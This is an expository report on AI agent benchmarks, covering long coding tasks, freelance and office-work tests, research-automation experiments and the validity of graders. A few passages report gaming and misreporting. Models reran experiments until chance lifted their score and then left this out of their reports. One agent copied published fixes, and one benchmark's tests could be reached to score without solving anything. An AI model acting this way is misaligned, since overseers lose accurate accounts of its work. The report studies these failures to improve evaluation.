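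Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 much bigger tasks in implementation, performance engineering, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research, each with a budget of 20 hours. In one, the agent has to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, in the programming language Zig. In others, it has to decode speech from recordings of brain activity or train a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times in the benchmark's own minimal harness. Each run receives a score from 0 to 100%, and the main score is the average over all runs and tasks.

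Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 57% on 1 September 2026, according to AnotherWrapper's *FrontierSWE v2* (2026). Partial credit suits work such as weather forecasting, where accuracy can always improve. But the average doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 finished 57% of the jobs and made no progress on the rest, or did a little over half of every job. That difference matters a great deal to someone who needs a working replacement for git.

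### Partial and complete success in LongCLI-Bench

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result. Its 20 tasks take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average and start from projects averaging 104 files. They cover building a program from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and refactoring. The researchers started with 958 university programming assignments and 50 real-world tasks, then removed those that OpenAI's Codex agent could already handle, so low scores partly reflect this selection.

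Like SWE-bench, LongCLI-Bench tests whether an agent meets the new requirements and whether existing features still work. The *step score* is the share of steps the agent completed, and the agent passes the task only if it completes every step and breaks nothing. Where possible, the tests check the state of the system, such as whether a web service is running, and not just whether the agent typed the command to start it. The table shows five of the nine agents, each with three runs per task.

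| Model | New requirements: step score | All new requirements met | Nothing broken | Whole task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 20.0% | 78.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.1% | 20.0% | 71.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.1% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.9% | 13.3% | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25.3% | 11.7% | 88.3% | 5.0% |

Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps but only a sixth of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best record of leaving existing features intact, probably because it changed so little. It broke something else in four of the seven runs in which it met all the new requirements. A score for avoiding damage is therefore misleading unless the agent also completed the work.

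More runs ended in the range below 30% of steps complete than in any other, and Feng and colleagues conclude that agents have particular trouble at the start. But a constant failure rate would produce much the same pattern. If an agent finishes 20% of tasks and is equally likely to fail at every point, its chance of getting past a fraction x of the work is 0.2^x. For x = 0.3 that is 62%, so 38% of its runs should end before the 30% mark. The table shows the same calculation for the other ranges and for DeepSeek-V3.1.

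| Steps completed | Opus 4.6: expected | Opus 4.6: observed | DeepSeek-V3.1: expected | DeepSeek-V3.1: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| 30% to 60% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 24.9% | 13.3% |
| 60% to 80% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 80% to under 100% | 7.6% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Opus 4.6's results closely fit the constant rate, so its many early failures don't show that the early steps were harder. DeepSeek-V3.1 fails early more often than the constant rate would predict. The comparison is rough because each column includes only 60 runs, and a step score counts completed steps without recording where an agent stopped.

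Once the agents in this experiment saw the test results, they could fix many errors they hadn't found unaided. When they were allowed up to three rounds, Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 15.0% to 40.0%. Giving Opus 4.6 a human-written plan without code at the start worked slightly better (58.3%) and took about a third of the time, so much of the difficulty must have been in deciding how to do the job. All the models date from February 2026 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

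### Extending their own code

In all of these tests, the agent hands in its work and never sees it again, whereas a programmer usually has to build on earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programs to build in stages, with 196 stages in total. One program, a tool for searching source code, starts with exact and pattern-based searches of Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on the code's structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

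At each stage, the agent starts with only the new specification and its code from the previous stage. The specification describes the program's external behavior and leaves the internal design to the agent. The agent never sees the tests, and a stage counts as solved only if the code passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier one.

No agent completed all the stages of any program. The table shows some of the 15 models. "Core" counts stages where the code passed the tests of behaviour the specification explicitly describes.

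| Model | Stages solved | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up with every "if" or loop. Each function has

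mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 160 / 320, or 0.5.

Code quality declined during most runs, with erosion rising in 77% of them and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python projects, which deteriorated less often and more slowly over their recorded histories. The comparison is uneven, because open-source projects grow over years under many reviewers, while these programs gained a major feature at every stage.

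It is harder to show that the messy code caused the failures. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later stages may just be harder. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving some agents a clean version of the program at a late stage and checking whether they did better. Orlanski and colleagues did not replace the agents' code because they wanted each agent to work with the consequences of its own choices.

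Their experiment with instructions suggests that messy code isn't the main cause. Asking for good code reduced initial verbosity by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly, cost 12.1% more per stage and passed slightly fewer tests. The benefits of cleaner code apparently didn't justify the extra cost over three to eight stages, though they might over a hundred.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 solved equal shares of the stages, but their code differed greatly in quality, which pass rates alone would not show. The OpenAI models also scored better than the Claude models on both measures, the reverse of what METR's maintainers found for GPT-5. OpenAI's newer models may write better code, or maintainers may value things the two measures don't capture, such as whether code follows a project's conventions.

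### Several skills or more of the same?

Results on short tests largely predict results on long ones, as they should if long tasks only require more of the same skill. Ho and colleagues' capability number, based on mostly short benchmarks, closely tracked time horizons. METR's data also show no extra penalty for length. Success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, although differences in difficulty between tasks could hide such a penalty.

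The reasons agents fail suggest that long tests measure something short coding tests leave out. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found that simple coding mistakes were rarely to blame. Some agents repeatedly ran the same failing command with superficial changes. Others mistook a fault in the system's setup for a bug in their code, broke features that had worked, or forgot earlier requirements. These are failures of agentic execution, so a long test mostly adds weight to that skill. DeepSWE, FrontierSWE and LongCLI-Bench still do not measure code quality.

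A fairer test would compare ten separate one-hour tasks with one ten-hour task made of ten connected parts of similar difficulty. If agents did worse on the connected task, the cause would be the connections, not the amount of work. None of these benchmarks includes that comparison. Fang and colleagues' experiment with groups of bugs, in which the connections did cause extra failures, comes closest.

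Some of METR's newest tasks test skills that longer tasks don't necessarily require. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The leading models can therefore complete a week of clearly specified work and still judge poorly which work is worth doing.

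## Tests built from whole pieces of professional work

Test makers can take a job that a professional has already done, give an agent the same instructions, and check whether the result is good enough to use. The job determines which skills are needed, so the test makers don't have to decide in advance which ones to combine.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished version. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and expects a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

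An evaluator compares the agent's work with the brief and with the professional's version, then gives one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work meets the brief less well than the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is also better overall.

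Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement because detailed rubrics often worked poorly. Design work, for example, could satisfy a rubric and still look unprofessional.

Manus, the best of the six agents at launch in October 2025, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The worst agent completed two, so the rates hardly distinguished them. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time.

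The evaluators' written reasons give more detail about what went wrong. Of the agents' deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed between one picture and the next. Some had several of these faults. A corrupted file is a definite lapse, since the agent could have tried to open it. Poor quality is much harder to interpret, because an ugly ring might come from bad taste, clumsy use of the modelling software, or never looking at the finished picture. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant watching or listening to something.

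### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was still "far beyond" the agents' capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

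The 2.5% completion rate was a reasonable measure of what agents could finish at the time, but a poor guide to how close they were to finishing more. If a project has ten independent parts and one bad part ruins it, raising an agent's success rate on each part from 69% to 91.5% raises the share of completed projects from about 2.5% to about 41%. All-or-nothing scores can therefore stay near zero while agents get much better at the individual parts, then rise quickly. The final gains are slow, because completing 90% of the projects would take a success rate of about 99% on each part.

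There were signs of this at launch. When evaluators chose the better of two agents' versions of the same project, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though almost none of the work was acceptable.

Some of the rise came from better working conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, gave them a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The model mattered too. In this set-up, Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, although Fable 5 had three times the budget because it costs more to run.

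Human evaluators remain important for these scores. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge calibrated on older models, but it then rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when people rated it at 6.3%. In one project that shows how this can happen, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. The LLM judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

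The rise rules out one version of the critics' argument, that realistic work is so different from benchmark tasks that models will remain near zero on it. It doesn't show that narrow tests were accurate all along. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard says that tests of isolated skills give limited insight into automation, and it presents the benchmark as a remedy. The November results give that view some support. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. The three models are much closer on FrontierCode 2.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 42.8% for Astra. A buyer who judged by the coding scores would have expected a small difference on freelance projects too.

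But the two tests cover different work as well as different combinations of skills. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser, and jobs that require teamwork or conversation with the client. A low score can therefore mean that a model processes images or audio poorly, and is weak evidence of whether it can combine code quality, agentic execution and tool use in a software project. Success didn't fall as the professionals' working time increased, so project length doesn't explain the failures and a time horizon can't summarise the results.

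### GDPval and the meaning of a win

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) appeared at about the same time, with very different results. Experienced professionals turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing legal documents and making spreadsheets and slide decks. The published results cover 220 of these tasks.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 240 freelance projects in 23 categories | 1,320 computer-based tasks from 44 occupations |
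| Average time for a professional | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| Judges | trained evaluators, who use the professional's version as a reference | experts in the occupation, who don't know whose work is whose |
| What counts as success | a client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's | the expert rates it as good as the professional's or better |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

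GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were tested on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and none scored above 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use real professional work, so calling a benchmark realistic doesn't specify how hard it is. GDPval was probably easier for the models because its tasks are shorter, a greater share of the work is documents, and the instructions include all the context a task needs. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people at work often have to find out what the task is, and that models did worse when they got less context.

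GDPval scores have risen further, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passing 70% in December 2025. Two equally good professionals compared with each other would each score more than 50%, because a tie counts as a success. If 10% of comparisons were ties, each would win 45% and score 55%. Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore slightly below parity, while anything over 70% is probably above it for these tasks.

A loss on GDPval is weaker evidence of failure than a rejection on the Remote Labor Index, because an expert who prefers the human report might still have been happy to use the model's. According to the experts, Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. Better prompts could reduce some of these failures. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5, among other things, to check its layouts by viewing them as images, it did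 so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

The scoring method can also change which model wins. AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, scores the same work in two ways. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 when judges compare their work directly, by 1,800 points to 1,785, but Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often. Even within one piece of work, meeting the requirements is evidently a different achievement from producing the version people prefer.

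GDPval is broad compared with other tests, but its tasks are still a sample. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Wang and colleagues matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government list of work activities. GDPval covered just under half of the list, more than any other benchmark. A model can also beat professionals on self-contained tasks and still not be a satisfactory colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

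### Finding out what the client needs

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both start from a finished brief. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues at Sierra and Princeton (2026), makes the agent work out the requirements first. In the original τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers, whereas here a coding agent acts as a developer and has to build the customer-service agent.

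The 53 tasks concern an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. They combine several parts, which the benchmark's makers can switch on or off:

- **Records.** The company's rules are scattered across handbooks, support transcripts, spreadsheets, screenshots, recorded calls and so on.
- **A client.** A language model plays a client who knows requirements that aren't in the records and reveals them only when asked.
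- **The company's systems.** The service agent must look up and change accounts through the company's own software interface, which sometimes has faults. A booking might go through and then report a timeout.
- **Existing code.** Some developers inherit a working but flawed program.
- **Models and a budget.** The developer chooses from about 20 models to run the service agent, and must keep the average cost of a conversation within a limit.

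The developer has eight hours and no internet access. It can test its service agent on conversations it makes up, but it never sees the real test. After it submits, simulated customers contact the service agent with requests such as canceling a flight or disputing a fee. A conversation passes if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the right information. The service agent's design and code quality don't affect the grade.

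The score also includes a penalty for overspending:

score = max(0, pass rate − overspend), where overspend = max(0, average cost / budget − 1).

A service agent that passes 60% of conversations but costs 10% more than the budget scores 50%. One developer found in testing that its agent had a pass rate of about 49% at three times the budget, submitted it anyway, and scored zero.

Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the best overall score, 23.9%. Service agents that an expert built with a model's help scored 82.2%, which shows that the tasks are mostly possible for someone with full information. That score isn't an estimate of how a human developer would do, because the expert was one of the benchmark's authors and already knew all the rules.

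The overall score hides large differences between the companies:

| Company | Tasks | Separate rules and facts | Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% |
| Shop | 6 | 119 | 72.8% |
| Telephone company | 6 | 155 | 48.2% |
| Bank | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% |

Two thirds of the tasks come from the bank. If all four companies counted equally, Opus 5 would score 45.7%, so the headline figure mostly reflects how badly developers coped with one large set of records. In the bank tasks that used all of the records, each developer opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They searched for keywords, as programmers do in code, and missed rules that their searches didn't turn up.

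The developers also asked the client too few questions. In tasks where 20 to 25 requirements were available only from the client, no developer asked more than four. One searched the records three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit and then gave up, although the client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked. Service agents whose developers asked no questions scored 16% on average, compared with 50% for those whose developers asked four. The questions may not explain the whole difference, because the developers weren't randomly assigned to ask them.

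A small experiment by Shi and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a cause. For the telephone company, they gave the developer a one-line hint that the service agent should sort customers' requests by purpose and review its actions before taking them, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. The developer could evidently build the better design but hadn't thought of it or tried it. Without such hints, developers nearly always used the simplest design, a single model calling tools in a loop.

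When a service agent fails a conversation, the score alone doesn't show whether its developer missed a rule, never asked about it, mishandled a fault in the company's systems or chose too weak a model. Switching off parts of the task one at a time could separate these causes, and a collection of real freelance projects doesn't allow that. The tradeoff is a simplified setting with only one client, whose requirements never change, and every rule exists somewhere for the developer to find. Each developer also had only one attempt per task, so results for individual tasks could differ considerably on a second try.

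### Research papers with sound engineering

Research is a useful case because agents can now do much of the practical work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data.

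Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had processors for experiments, open internet access and $3,000 to spend on model use. Apart from fixes to the harness, it completed the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

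The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped any idea that failed. In the project on unfamiliar data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of that kind could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

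More feedback of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults the authors later raised, and over 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

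Some of these failures, such as forgetting the page limit and using time badly, are failures of agentic execution. But none of the three skills in coding and agent tests covers deciding what evidence would answer a question. The result supports the critics' claim that good scores on the parts can overstate performance on the whole. It also suggests that a test combining code quality, agentic execution and tool use could overstate that performance. Kirgis and colleagues contrast these projects with an earlier one, in which an older model built and released an iPhone app on its own. A model may be able to do a whole job when it is clear what the finished product should do.

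Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, and saw most of the same failures, so OpenClaw probably didn't cause them. The underlying cause is unclear, and the researchers disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early conclusion.

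### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI replaced the expert's grade with a measurement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper, which neither model had seen, that teaches a model from its own mistakes. The comparison is

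share of the gain = (agent's result − starting method) / (human method − starting method).

Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. On a more generous reading Sol recovered 35%, but the lower figure accounts for its method making training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so this result may understate what the underlying model could do.

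Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Sol's report left this out and Fable 5's barely mentioned it, so both reports made the work look better than it was. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable dishonesty in their two projects, where the agents reported their negative results openly. The difference might come from the goal, since an agent told to beat a score has more reason to look for lucky runs than one told to write a good paper.

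A low share of the gain can mean that the model produced no good idea, or that it produced one but couldn't make it work. Other experiments suggest that models rarely produce new ideas. Prime Intellect had several models compete to improve a training procedure, and the winning methods all resembled published ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low for novelty.

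Epoch AI also checked whether coming up with the human method was the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, appeared to know the method from their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI then gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three models matched the paper's result, so part of the failure must lie in carrying out the method.

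## Why combined tests are hard to build and to interpret

A single score from a combined test rarely shows what went wrong, which is why Epoch AI needed a second experiment. Combined tests are also hard to build, because a task that needs more skills usually needs a longer description, a more complicated computer set-up, and a grader that can judge more than whether code works.

### Saying what is wanted without saying how

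SWE-bench takes each task's tests from one programmer's fix, so the tests can require that programmer's choices, as OpenAI's auditors found. Gorinova and colleagues point out that such tests are fair only if the task description leaves the agent no real design choices. A small bug fix can come close to meeting this condition. But developers also ask agents to design an interface, upgrade a dependency or choose between two architectures, and in those tasks the choice is part of the skill being tested.

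The simplest remedy is to put the necessary details in the task description. *FeatureBench* (2026) gives the agent the interface that its code must provide, and Raghavendra and colleagues do the same in 64% of the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas. The hidden tests can then call the code regardless of how it works internally. This makes the test fairer, but it no longer measures whether the agent can design a good interface itself.

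Gorinova and colleagues prefer to test properties that every correct solution shares. A property test checks a general rule on many inputs, for example that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as before. A differential test runs the agent's program and a correct program on the same inputs and compares the results. If a benchmark keeps a human solution, they want the benchmark's makers to state which of that solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental. For design quality, they suggest rules that many different solutions could meet, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it. They think the central open problem in testing coding agents is how to write such rules without dictating the approach.

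Rubrics can be too narrow in the same way. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs, based on the bug report and the human fix. Engineers changed 44 of the drafts. In 31 they removed needless demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they loosened requirements that fitted only the human fix. An LLM judge accepted 66% of the patches that engineers considered valid when it used the unedited drafts, and 93% when it used the edited rubrics. The edits were fairly small, with a median of 14% of the draft's length.

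### When the correct answer fails

Even a fair test gives wrong results if the software around it doesn't work. Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes how a research team tried to use FeatBench, the benchmark of 156 new features that Shayanfar and colleagues also studied. The team first submitted the human reference solutions, which should all have passed, but on average only 37.31% did.

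The team found several causes:

- Some tasks lacked software that the project needed. Tasks from one project, Conan, make up about a third of the benchmark and failed every time, apparently because of a configuration fault in a build tool.
- The grader asked the testing program to run individual tests, which caused unexpected failures. The repaired version runs whole test files and looks up the results it needs.
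- Some tests failed when they ran at the same time as others.
- Some tasks needed a different memory allowance.

| Set-up | Tasks | Runs | Reference solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 156 | 5 | 37.31% |
| First round of software repairs | 156 | 5 | 83.33% |
| Moved to Harbor, a shared platform for running benchmarks | 156 | 10 | 95.19% |
| Harbor, without the last unreliable tasks and tests | 155 | 10 | 99.81% |

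The team's success rate of 99.81% corresponds to three failures in 1,550 attempts. They reached it while keeping 99.8% of the original tests in the final version.

These faults also affected models' scores. GPT-5 scored 21.8% in the original set-up and 41.03% after the first round of repairs. The failures were partly random. In 20 runs after the first repairs, only 66 of the 156 reference solutions passed every time, so even an agent that answered every task correctly would have received different scores from run to run.

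SWE-bench Verified was in much better condition, but only 90.8% of its reference solutions passed on the team's first attempt. Using fresh copies of the official software raised the pass rate to 96.2%, and moving off the company network raised it to 98.56%. One harness also copied each project to a second folder but kept running the tests on the first, so the agent's changes had no effect on the result.

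The Centre for Software Excellence recommends two checks before anyone tests a model. The reference solutions should score 100%, and an agent that does nothing should score 0%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in τ-bench that the second check would have exposed. In 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, the right response is to refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader only checked that the database hadn't changed, so an agent that did nothing passed all of those tasks and beat the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o.

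Neither check can show whether a different correct solution would pass. For example, the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified mostly accept their reference solutions. A benchmark that passes both checks can also break later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, no longer worked because the live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. Testing agents on frozen copies of the websites would prevent this.

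### How well LLM judges agree with people

Software can check whether code runs, but benchmarks that grade code quality usually need an LLM judge. Researchers often measure its agreement with people by *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, three engineers and an LLM judge decided whether each of 115 patches was a valid fix. After discussion, the engineers accepted 44. The judge accepted 41 of those, plus 22 that the engineers had rejected. The judge and the engineers therefore agreed on 90 patches, or 78.3%. Chance alone would give 48.9%, so

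κ = (0.783 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.57.

The errors don't cancel out. The judge would report that 55% of the patches were valid, while the engineers' figure was 38%.

Other researchers have tested judges on different kinds of question. The table includes results from Raghavendra and colleagues, *ProjDevBench* (2026), *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The measures differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

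| What the judge decided | Source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the solution meet this one rubric item? | Raghavendra and colleagues | kappa 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Does the code break an explicit requirement? | *ProjDevBench* | kappa 0.71 |
| Is the patch a valid fix? | Shi and colleagues | kappa 0.57 |
| How many problems of each of 18 kinds does the patch have? | *When Single Agent Is Enough* | correlation 0.40 to 0.68 |
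| How readable is the code, from 1 to 5? | He and colleagues | alpha 0.17 to 0.19 |

(Alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Judges do best on narrow yes-or-no questions, which is a good reason to split a rubric into small items. But whoever writes the rubric then has the harder job of deciding which items matter. A judge and a programmer can agree that a patch leaves an old function in place without knowing whether a maintainer would reject the patch for that reason.

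Low agreement with the judge sometimes reflects disagreement among people. Three engineers who each wrote their own rubric for the same bugs had an agreement of only 0.31 on 52 patches, while three new engineers who shared a rubric reached 0.66. In the main experiment, the engineers had initially disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted.

He and colleagues show that the choice of human comparison can make a judge look better than it is. Nine computer science students rated 124 pieces of Java code for readability, and their agreement with one another was 0.23. An older model, Mistral Large, had an agreement of 0.28 with the students' median rating, so it seemed to do better than a person. But a median is easier to agree with than a single student's rating because it evens out individual quirks. When each student was compared with the median of the other eight, the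 students scored 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored clearly lower, at 0.17 to 0.19. Two methods that combine several judgements scored 0.46 and 0.52, about as well as a student, but they did much worse than people at judging descriptions of code changes. The students weren't professional reviewers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well these models would match a project's maintainers.

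A judge's occasional errors matter more when a solution has to meet every item on a rubric. Suppose a perfect solution is graded on 17 compulsory items, and the judge is right on each one 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the solution passes with probability 0.97^17, or about 60%.

Measuring a judge's errors first makes its results easier to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) describes a judge tested on 292 cases that people had already labelled. It accepted none of the bad solutions but only 64.6% of the good ones. If such a judge accepts half of a model's solutions, the true share of good ones is nearer 77% (50 / 0.646). But the same judge later accepted four of the five model-written solutions that failed a simple check of the code's structure. Its perfect record on bad solutions didn't hold for new material, and judges shouldn't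 be used for checks that a program can do. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) adds that judges' decisions depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the instructions, so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same version of the judge.

### Keeping agents away from the answers

An agent that can search the web, read files and run programs may be able to find the answer or interfere with the grading. A combined test is supposed to measure those abilities, so taking them away isn't a good solution.

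Dan and colleagues' finding that an agent had copied published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro is one example. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, left its tests within the agent's reach, so an agent could have scored 100% without solving anything. That doesn't mean any ranked model did so. When Raghavendra and colleagues searched the records of their runs for attempts to look up solutions, they found visits to a code-hosting site in only 4 of 210 runs, and all four failed.

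The basic protections are to keep solutions and tests out of the agent's environment, delete the project's later history, and grade the result in a clean copy. Internet access is harder to handle. Cutting it off stops agents from finding solutions, but it also stops them from reading documentation, which programmers do routinely. *FeatureBench* instead blocks a list of addresses, and FrontierCode 1.1 gives no credit to runs that looked up the solution, but both approaches depend on someone knowing where the solutions are.

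### From a checklist to automated audits

Zhu and colleagues turned many of these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It has three parts:

- **Task validity.** An agent should be able to complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity.** The grader should report a success if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
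- **Reporting.** The makers should publish their data and methods, disclose known flaws and estimate their effect, give measures of uncertainty, and compare results with simple baselines.

The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test whose grader had sometimes accepted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked. The repairs reduced the overestimate of success rates by 33 percentage points.

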